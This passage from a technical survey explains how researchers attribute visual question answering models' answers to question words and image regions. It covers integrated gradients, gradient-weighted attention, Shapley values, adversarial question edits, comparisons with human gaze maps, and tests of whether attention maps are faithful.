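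Agrawal and colleagues also deleted all words of one type at a time. Across all questions, deleting wh-words changed the most answers, which agrees with Goyal and colleagues' part-of-speech result. But adjectives mattered most in yes/no questions, such as "Is the cup empty?", and nouns mattered most in questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number.

### Integrated gradients

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, first looked for words that a model ignored, then used them to design edits. They scored the words with integrated gradients, which measure the gradient along a whole path instead of only at the actual question. Let *F* be the probability of the answer, *x* the numbers that represent the question and *x*′ an uninformative baseline. The score of entry *i* is

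$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The program scores each entry of a word's vector by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the question and multiplying the average by the change in that entry. It then adds up the entries' scores to get the word's score.

The toy model from the first section, where the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows why this helps. At *x* = 6, the ordinary gradient is only 0.0025. The average gradient between 0 and 6 is 0.083, and multiplying it by 6 gives 0.498, which is how much the probability falls when *x* drops from 6 to 0. With several inputs, the scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), and individual scores can be negative.

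The scores depend on the baseline. Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the photograph and replaced the question with padding, a filler token, so their scores explain the difference between asking this question and asking nothing about the same photograph. A tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, also sets the image to zero. It approximates the integral with 30 steps, then adds up the scores separately for the words and the pixels. A word can score differently under the two baselines because only the second removes the visual evidence that the word might combine with.

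Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions that the model answered the same way when given an empty question, because the scores for those questions are uninformative. But the words in those questions had the least effect on the answer, so maps of the remaining questions probably make the model look more responsive to words than it was overall.

### Ignored words and attacks

Their model was a recurrent network with attention over the image, and its accuracy was 61.1%. It correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words in the question, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. Edits to the question supported these scores, because the model still answered "very" when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and even when they asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

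To test this more widely, Mudrakarta and colleagues listed the words that most often received the top score and deleted all other words from the validation questions. With only "color" left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy, but much of that did not depend on the word, since the model kept 44.3% with no words at all.

The empty-question result is weak evidence for their conclusion that the model relied largely on the image. With empty questions, the model kept 44.3% of its 61.1% accuracy, or about 27%. That is close to the 28% that an image-only model reached in the original VQA study, where a question-only model reached 50%. Agrawal and colleagues found that adding the question to the image changed about 40% more answers than adding the image to the question. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the model relied on a few generic question words.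 The top six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", which mostly indicate the type of answer required.

One of their attacks replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun that usually had a low score, such as "tweet" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses. If a photograph shows only a banana, a person asked "What color is the tweet?" might also say "yellow".

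Another attack added a phrase before the question that did not change its meaning. Mudrakarta and colleagues built the phrases from generic words that the model found important, and compared them with phrases made of words that it did not:

| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| Attack: "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| Attack: "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| Attack: "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
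| All three attacks combined | 19.0% |
| Control: "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| Control: "tell me" | 51.3% |
| Control: "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three controls combined | 46.9% |

The controls make this good evidence that the scores had identified words that could mislead the model. Even a harmless phrase lowered the model's accuracy by several points, probably because such phrases were rare in its training questions. But "in not many words" lowered it by 28.6 points, compared with 11.3 for "answer this for me", which is also four words long.

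### Attention weighted by its gradient

Attention weights do not show whether a token counts for or against an answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined them with gradients. For each attention weight, they computed how much the answer's score would change if that weight increased slightly. They multiplied this gradient by the weight, set negative products to 0 and averaged over the heads:

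$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two matrices. *R* records how relevant each input token is to each token's current state. It starts as the identity matrix, and the program updates it at every layer.

Suppose a single-stream model has three tokens: [CLS], the word "banana" and a region with the fruit. After the first layer, "banana" has already picked up a relevance of 0.4 from the region. In the second layer, two heads update [CLS]:

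| Source | Head 1: weight × gradient | Head 2: weight × gradient | Mean after dropping negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| "banana" | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Region | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.15 |

If the other two tokens receive nothing in this layer, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.15&0.15\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.15&0.21\\0&1&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

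The top row belongs to [CLS] and gives final scores of 0.15 for the word and 0.21 for the region. The region gets 0.15 directly and 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 through the word. Like attention rollout, the method counts indirect influence, but it also produces a different map for each candidate answer.

Dropping the negative products has a drawback similar to that of the guided rule. The region's effects in the two heads cancel out, but the method still assigns it 0.15. A word that only lowers the answer's score gets no relevance, so it looks the same in the map as a word that has no effect on the score.

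Two-stream models such as LXMERT need four tables, one for each combination of text and image, and extra rules for the layers that connect the streams. Chefer and colleagues also tested the word scores by deleting words in order of relevance. Their method clearly outperformed raw attention and rollout in both LXMERT and VisualBERT.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the sign of a token's score matches its effect on the answer. They removed the token with the largest score and measured the change in the answer's probability. A positive score has the wrong sign if removing the token makes the answer more likely. Across nine datasets, two of them for VQA, raw attention was among the worst methods. Methods that combine attention with gradients made far fewer sign errors, but most of the methods tested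 still had a problem with them.

Chefer and colleagues' method remains in use for current models. *AnswerMap* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline for Qwen3-VL.

### Question words behind a longer answer

A model that writes a whole sentence has no single answer token to explain. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extended the relevance method to these longer answers by running one backward pass for each generated token. Within a layer, it gives more weight to heads that concentrate their attention where the gradient is positive. Across layers, it gives more weight to those with large gradients and those near the output. The result is a score *R*(*t*, *j*) for the relevance of each input token *j* to each generated token *t*.

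The program then combines the scores over the whole answer. For a question word *j*, the total is

$$\tilde R_j=\sum_t\beta_t\,R(t,j),\qquad \beta_t=\frac{p_t\,v_t}{\sum_k p_k\,v_k}$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and *v*<sub>t</sub> is the average relevance of the image to that token. The image map uses the relevance of the prompt in place of *v*<sub>t</sub>. In one example, the model answers "What type of condiment is on the top shelf second from the right?" with a sentence about a jar of mustard, and the map highlights "condiment" and "right".

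This weighting makes the word map less useful for finding language priors. Suppose a model answers "Yellow, in a bowl" to a question about a banana, with a probability of 0.9 for both "yellow" and "bowl". If "yellow" came mostly from the language prior, its image relevance might be 0.01, compared with 0.04 for "bowl". Between these two tokens alone, "yellow" would get a weight of 0.2 and "bowl" 0.8. The map would then show the question words that triggered the prior only faintly, although "yellow" is the part of the answer that most needs explaining.

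Shen tested the image maps by deleting patches but only gave examples of the word scores. Replacing highlighted words such as "condiment" or "right" would show whether they affected the model's answer.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a method for dividing a reward fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are tokens and the reward is the probability of the answer. Let *v*(*S*) be that probability when the model receives only the tokens in the set *S*, with the others masked. For *n* tokens, the value of token *j* is

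$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as adding the tokens one at a time, recording how much adding token *j* changes the probability, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

Suppose the question is again "How many dogs are there?", now with the answer "2" and the photograph held fixed, and that "are" and "there" have no effect. With no words, or only "dogs", the probability of "2" is 0.10. Either "how" or "many" is enough to signal a counting question and raise the probability to 0.60, and having both adds nothing. Adding "dogs" to a counting question raises the probability to 0.80.

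Deleting only "how" or only "many" therefore does not change the probability, while deleting "dogs" lowers it by 0.20. The Shapley value of "how" is the average amount it adds to the probability across the six orders in which the three words can be added. "How" comes first in two orders and adds 0.50 each time. In one order it comes after only "dogs" and adds 0.70. In the other three it comes after "many" and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.7/6, or 0.28.

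None of these probabilities determines the gradient, so the gradient lengths below are separate assumptions:

| Word | Gradient length | Fall when deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "how" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "many" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "dogs" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Each method ranks a different word or pair of words highest, and none is wrong, because they measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny shift in a word's vector. Deletion measures whether the answer depends on the word when all the others are present. The Shapley value measures what the word adds on average, including when most of the question is missing. *AnswerMap* similarly distinguishes image regions that are necessary for an answer from those that are sufficient on their own. In the example, "how" is sufficient but not necessary to signal a counting question.

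The Shapley values add up to 0.70, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.80. If the baseline is a question with these words masked, integrated gradients divide the same total, but may do so differently because they depend on the model's behaviour along the path from the masked question to the full one. Deleting a word directly tests whether the model's output changes without it. Shapley values are better at revealing words with overlapping roles, but they rely on the model's response to fragments such as "dogs" alone, which are unlike the questions it was trained on.

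### The shares of text and image

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to estimate how much a model relies on each kind of input. They add up the absolute values for the text tokens, Φ<sub>T</sub>, and for the image patches, Φ<sub>I</sub>, and compute the text share:

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

The usual alternative to Shapley values is to remove the image and measure how far accuracy falls. That method misses some uses of the image. If a model calls a green banana "brown" with the photograph and "yellow" without it, both answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change even though the image changed the answer. Shapley values do not depend on whether the answer is right. They also measure changes in the model's output, unlike modality importance, which adds up the attention of [CLS].

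An exact calculation would require running the model on every subset of tokens, which means more than a trillion runs for 40 tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sampled about twice as many subsets as there were tokens. On VQA questions, the text share was 51.5% for LXMERT and 66.7% for ALBEF, another transformer from that period.

In Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, the method covers models that generate text. The program computes Shapley values for every generated token, rescales them and takes the average. The results for 100 VQA questions were:

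| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% |

The last column is for explanations the models generated after answering. All four models relied more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it, so an explanation that describes the photograph in detail is weak evidence that the answer depended on those details. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the tokens' contributions to the answer and to the explanation were also slightly negatively related (a similarity of −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1).

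A high text share does not mean that a model could answer without the image. Suppose an answer requires nine question words and one image patch, and its probability falls from 1 to 0 if any is missing. Each of the ten tokens then has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the text share is 90%. Parcalabescu and Frank adjusted the number of patches to match the length of the text, but extra patches with no effect would get a value of 0 and leave the share at 90%. The text share also counts any instructions in the prompt. The figures show that masking text affected the probability of these answers much more than masking patches did, but they do not measure the language prior.

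Computing time limits how many questions researchers can examine. Comparing answers with explanations took about 7 minutes per example on one graphics processor, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

### Editing questions for current models

Newer models handle longer and more varied questions, but small edits can still change their answers. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had a language model rephrase questions without changing their meaning. For the same photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

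On NaturalBench, a dataset that pairs each question with two images requiring different answers, more than 60% of this model's answers stayed the same under every rephrasing. Only about half stayed the same under both the rephrasings and a set of mostly small changes to the image. A word map for one phrasing may therefore not apply to another. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that stable answers were much more likely to be correct, so a change of answer under rephrasing is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

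Extra details can also mislead models. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, had four models add details to questions, such as an object's colour or its position next to something else. Some details were unnecessary, and others were ambiguous or false. Human workers checked that the original answer still applied and corrected edits that changed it. The same four models, all from 2023 or 2024, then answered 480 yes/no and counting questions with and without the details:

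| Model answering | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | 13.3% |

The GPT-4o figure needs caution because it includes a 38% fall on questions Gemini had edited. That fall is hard to reconcile with the significance test Shah and colleagues report for the same comparison. On 480 questions, a test statistic of 15 means a net loss of at most about 85 correct answers, which would be a 38% fall only if GPT-4o had originally answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Without this comparison, GPT-4o's average fall is 4.0%.

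These losses are smaller than those from the 2018 prefix attacks, but the experiments are not equivalent. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose words to exploit one model's weaknesses, while Shah and colleagues added details without using word scores. Their results show that irrelevant words can matter, but not whether a word map would have identified them.

The same edit can also affect models differently. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), one rewording of a question about synthetic traffic images raised Ovis2-1B's accuracy by 21.0 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's by 33.2 points. Words that are important to one model may therefore not be important to another.

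The position of the question also matters. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared prompts that placed the same question before or after the image. Putting the question first lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 8.1 points on NaturalBench and 9.5 on Winoground, a test of how words combine. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. Since each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, question words placed before the image cannot incorporate visual information. Deleting words one at a time would not reveal this effect, because it comes from the order of the prompt, not any particular word.

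## Comparing the maps with where people look

Editing a question tests word maps. To test image maps, the 2016 studies recorded which parts of a photograph people used to answer a question, then measured how closely a model's map matched those parts.

### Sharpening a blurred photograph

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave crowd workers a question and a blurred photograph. Workers dragged the mouse over the parts that would help answer the question, and each stroke made those parts sharper. The sharpened area became the human attention map.

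Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw only the question and the blurred image, and they often stopped too early. Asked how many players were visible, a worker might find two and miss a third. In the second, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. The third added the original photograph. Other people then answered 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% of the questions correctly using the partly sharpened images from the three versions, compared with 80.0% using the original photographs.

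They chose the second version, so their maps mark regions that are nearly sufficient for a person to answer correctly. They collected maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

### Rank correlation

To compare two maps, Das and colleagues shrink both to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, rank the 196 cells in each by their values, and correlate the ranks. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a cell's two ranks and *n* is the number of cells, the correlation without ties is

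$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Here is an invented example with five cells:

| Cell | Person: value | Rank | Model: value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.70 | 1 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Bowl | 0.20 | 2 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Table | 0.06 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Wall | 0.03 | 4 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Window | 0.01 | 5 | 0.18 | 5 |

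The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The score is high even though the model's map is almost flat and its highest value is on the wrong object. Das and colleagues chose ranks because a model's attention can become sharper or more diffuse without changing the order of the cells.

Rank correlation gives background cells as much weight as relevant ones. If a person sharpened 20 of the 196 cells, the other 176 are tied, and Das and colleagues break ties by adding tiny random numbers. Even a map that ranked the 20 cells first and in the right order would then score only about 0.28 on average. Different people's maps for the same question had a mean correlation of 0.623, so the real maps must usually have covered more of the image.

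### The 2016 scores

Three studies used the 1,374 validation questions. Das and colleagues tested two models with built-in attention, the Stacked Attention Network and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. Goyal and colleagues tested guided backpropagation and occlusion on the recurrent model without attention. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) tested a third method on that same model.

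| Map | Model explained | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | – | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | Recurrent, no attention | 0.136 |
| Occlusion | Recurrent, no attention | 0.173 |
| Attention weights | Stacked Attention | 0.249 |
| Attention weights, question level | Hierarchical Co-Attention | 0.264 |
| Guided backpropagation | Recurrent, no attention | 0.292 |
| Bright spot in the centre | – | 0.458 |
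| Prediction of free viewing | – | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | – | 0.623 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model without an attention mechanism may still be using relevant regions implicitly. The correlations are clearly above chance, but a map with the same bright spot in the centre for every photograph and question correlates much better with where people look than any of the model maps do. So does the output of a program that predicts where people look when they view a photograph freely for three seconds. People tend to ask about prominent objects, and photographers tend to put those in the middle.

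To reduce this effect, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central spot. On the remaining questions, scores fell to −0.063 for the free-viewing program, 0.038 for the Stacked Attention Network and 0.114 for the question-level maps of the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. Some of the agreement therefore reflects the question. But this selection keeps only cases where people's attention was away from the centre, so it penalises any map that favours the centre. Goyal and colleagues did not report a corrected score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.292 for guided backpropagation comes from centrally placed objects.

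Grad-CAM's 0.136 looks much worse than 0.292, but the two scores are only partly comparable. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of the image network, which holds a set of feature maps *A*<sup>k</sup>, each a coarse grid showing where a visual feature occurs. It averages the gradient of the answer's score *y* over each grid's *Z* cells and uses the result as that feature's weight:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

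Both studies cite the same VQA model and follow Das and colleagues' protocol on the same questions, but neither names the image network used for its score. They also handle negative values differently. Goyal and colleagues take absolute values, so a region that counts strongly against the answer ranks high. Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, so such a region ties for last place. This difference may partly explain the gap between their scores.

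### Eye tracking on images and questions

Sharpening an image with a mouse is slow and deliberate. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) instead tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read a question and then viewed the photograph. The dataset covers 3,990 questions, chosen because they are easy for people but hard for models. Each question has recordings from three people.

To check the recordings, they masked 300 photographs so that only the areas people had looked at remained visible. Two new participants answered 62.43% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.87% for those who saw the full images. The gaze maps correlated more closely with those of AiR-D, an eye-tracking dataset described in *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), than with the mouse-based maps of Das and colleagues (0.710 versus 0.612), so the recording method affects what counts as human attention.

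Sood and colleagues compared the recordings with the attention weights of five models that had done well in the VQA Challenges of 2017 to 2020:

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation, image | Correlation, question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid cells | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, detected regions | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

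The image scores are about twice those of 2016, but a central spot scores 0.473 on these recordings. The most accurate model has the lowest agreement with where people look, which counts against the 2016 study's idea that better models attend more like people do. That idea was based on two models whose scores differed by 0.015. Models that use detected regions may have an advantage here because detectors put boxes around objects, where people tend to look.

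The scores also depend on how researchers extract and draw the maps. For a master's thesis, *Analysing Human vs. Neural Attention in VQA*, Ma (2024) repeated the MCAN comparison and obtained correlations of 0.684 with regions and 0.648 with grid cells. The grid model's accuracy, 70.19%, was almost the same as in the original study, but its correlation was 0.139 higher, a larger difference than between any two models in the table.

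The correlations are much weaker for question words. For three of the five models they are slightly below 0, so the words these models attend to most are not the ones people look at longest. Questions are also short, so a single swap in the ranking can change the score a lot. In a five-word question, swapping the two highest-ranked words lowers a perfect correlation of 1 to 0.9, while swapping the highest- and lowest-ranked words lowers it to −0.6.

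Even so, Sood and colleagues found that all five models were more likely to answer correctly when their attention to the question was closer to people's. For attention to the image, they report this relation for only three models, and for one of them, Pythia, the test statistic of 1.83 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. They conclude that making text attention more human-like would improve accuracy. The regression doesn't establish this, because its only predictors were the correlations and their interaction. Short, simple questions could produce the same relation if they lead to both human-like attention and correct answers.

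Gaze is also a poor guide to which words matter. A reader can take in "how many" at a glance and still depend on it completely, while a long or rare word takes more time to read whether or not it affects the answer. Sood and colleagues tested only attention weights, so their results don't show how well the word gradients of Goyal and colleagues agree with human reading.

### Gaze and current models

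The most detailed recent comparison of human gaze with current models' attention used image description rather than question answering. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 49 people viewing 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. For each model and task, the researchers chose the attention head that best matched people's gaze, then scored it on other photographs.

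They handled the central bias better than the 2016 study did, by computing a partial correlation instead of discarding data. The partial correlation measures the agreement that remains after accounting for where people look on average in the other photographs.

| Map | Scene: raw | Scene: corrected | Person's attention: raw | Person's attention: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D | 0.234 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.185 |
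| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 0.233 | −0.005 | 0.203 | −0.005 |
| Another person | 0.248 | 0.203 | 0.272 | 0.237 |

These values aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because each is an average over comparisons that use one person's gaze and a much finer grid. Relative to the agreement between people, Molmo's best head matches gaze very well, even after the correction, while Qwen3.5's does not, especially for describing scenes. But Molmo has 784 heads, and a good match in one of them isn't evidence that the model's output depended on that head.

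Christian and colleagues also trained four small captioning models, and the results show the weakness of rank correlation. The two models with recurrent decoders spread their attention almost evenly, with some weight on about 195 of 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The recurrent models' agreement with people was still 81% to 89% as high as people's agreement with each other. They scored higher than the two models with transformer decoders, whose attention was more concentrated, because rank correlation compares only the order of the patches, and tiny differences in weight were enough to produce a human-like order.

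Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked GPT-4o to predict where people would look in 33 scenes and found that the predicted regions broadly matched the gaze of ten participants. This tests how well the model predicts human attention, which may have little to do with its own attention weights.

### Training models to match people

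If models rely on the wrong parts of an image, human maps might be used to correct them. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this on a model that attends to detected regions, using the maps of Das and colleagues for about 6% of the data. For each region, they computed a human importance score from the average human attention inside the box, *E*<sub>in</sub>, and outside it, *E*<sub>out</sub>:

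$$s=\frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}}$$

A box with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The model's own importance score for a region is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Training penalises every pair of regions that the two scores rank differently. If people rank the bananas above the produce stand, but the model's importance scores are 0.1 for the bananas and 0.4 for the stand, the pair adds 0.3 to the penalty. A second term in the training objective rewards correct answers as usual.

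They tested the method on VQA-CP, a rearrangement of the VQA data in which the usual answers differ between training and test questions. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training and "volleyball" in the test. Accuracy rose by 7 points to 46.73%. When they applied the same penalty to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients, language bias did not fall. They explain that later layers can still ignore the image even when attention is on the right region.

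Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human maps were responsible for the gain. They repeated the training with random importance scores and with reversed scores, which taught the model to rely on regions people considered irrelevant. They also trained a model without maps, adding only a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards 0 on a small part of the data.

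| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | Ordinary VQA, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Reversed maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random maps, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on all answers, fixed 1% of data | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Irrelevant regions helped as much as relevant ones, and the models trained with human and reversed maps were either both right or both wrong on 89.7% of the test questions. Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as regularisation, in which the extra training makes the model lose what it learned about which answers were frequent. This helps when the test set has different answer frequencies, but lowers accuracy on the training questions and on ordinary VQA, where the old frequencies still hold.

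The human maps did have some effect on the model's gradients. For each correct answer, Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region the answer was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant according to the annotations. The model trained on human maps passed this test more often than those trained on reversed or random maps, but only for 29.76% of its correct answers.

Human guidance may still be useful despite this result. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that such experiments assume the model's input contains the relevant information. When the input consists of detected regions, it often doesn't, as with the hair dryer that had no box. They found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this.

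Later work extends the idea. *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2023) builds predictions of human attention to both the image and the question into a model's attention layers. *ChartGaze* (2025) adds a penalty for differences between a vision-language model's attention and people's gaze on charts, with more weight on the areas people looked at most. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) uses recorded eye movements to train a model to pair each step of its written reasoning with a location in the image.

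A model trained this way will tend to produce human-like maps because its training rewards them, so the resemblance is no longer independent evidence of how the model reaches its answers. Tests with reversed and random gaze maps, like those of Shrestha and colleagues, would show whether any gain in accuracy comes from the human data.

### Why agreement measures plausibility

How closely a map matches where people look depends both on how the model reached its answer and on whether the map shows this correctly. If a model answers "yellow" to a question about a banana's color from its language prior, a faithful image map should have a correlation near 0 with a human map. A method that highlighted the banana anyway would score higher, even though its map would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

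In an example from the Grad-CAM study, a model was asked "What is the person hitting?" and answered "Tennis ball". Selvaraju and colleagues judged from the map that the model had relied on context without using the ball. If they are right, the map was useful because it differed from what a person would have marked.

A low score is therefore ambiguous. Occlusion's 0.173 could mean that occlusion gives poor maps or that the recurrent model relied on parts of the image that people don't need. The regions people sharpened are nearly enough for a person to answer the question, but a model might also be able to answer it from other parts of the photograph.

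Wrong answers also complicate the comparison, and recurrent models of this type get roughly four in ten questions wrong. Das and colleagues' workers marked the evidence for the correct answer, while Goyal and colleagues' maps explain whichever answer the model gave, so when the model is wrong, the comparison is between evidence for two different answers. For this reason, Selvaraju and colleagues used only correct answers in the HINT study, arguing that it is hard to define the right evidence for a wrong answer.

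Methods can also rank differently depending on whether their maps are compared with where people look or with the effects of occlusion. On 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps of image classifiers with the change in the model's score when they covered each patch. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. In the VQA comparison with people, guided backpropagation scored higher, 0.292 against 0.136. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and images were different, but they don't show that the method that agrees best with people is the most faithful.

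## Do the maps show what the answer depends on?

A map can match where people look and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so a test of faithfulness has to compare the map with the model's behaviour. The argument over what such tests show began with text models. According to the short account in *AnswerMap*, Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights can yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, which, according to Liu and colleagues, disputed the earlier experiments and argued that attention can give faithful explanations in certain cases.

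The attention formula is consistent with both positions. If two words have the same value vector, (1, 0), swapping their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the output at (1, 0). The heatmap reverses, but the answer cannot change. If the value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the output from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which may change the answer. How much the weights matter therefore depends on the model and the input.

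To test whether the maps show what the answer depends on, some studies of vision-language models check whether properties of the map predict a correct answer. Others delete the parts of the image that the map marks and check whether the answer changes.

### Focused attention and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention is concentrated. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to the image patches over all heads and rescaled it to sum to 1. They then computed the entropy of the resulting weights *m*<sub>s</sub>:

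$$H=-\sum_{s} m_s\log m_s$$

The entropy is 0 if one patch receives all the attention and log 576, or about 6.36, if LLaVA's 576 patches receive equal shares. Another measure is the number of separate clusters that the most attended patches form.

The 3,090 questions included 1,000 from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the image, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy. The 95% confidence interval for the cluster correlation runs from −0.034 to 0.036, and even at 0.036 the number of clusters would account for only about 0.1% of the variation in correctness. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster when it was asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", but it wrongly answered "no".

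These two measures describe the shape of the attention but not its location, so a sharp peak on an irrelevant background patch counts as focused. Averaging over all heads also hides the few that locate objects well. When Mann and colleagues kept only the heads that contributed most to the answer, attention features explained at best 0.7% of the variation in correctness for Qwen2-VL and 0.8% for LLaVA, but 8% for PaliGemma. The PaliGemma figure corresponds to a weak but not negligible correlation of about 0.28.

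Attention carries some information about whether an answer is correct, but a viewer cannot get it from how sharp a heatmap looks. Mann and colleagues scored trained classifiers by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725, and one that used the model's internal state in a single layer reached 0.956 on POPE.

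A second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same correlations on the same number of questions. It is not independent confirmation, because the first paper's seven authors also signed it and both papers link to the same code. The papers also give different scores for PaliGemma's internal-state classifier on a set of open-ended questions, 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other, although these should match.

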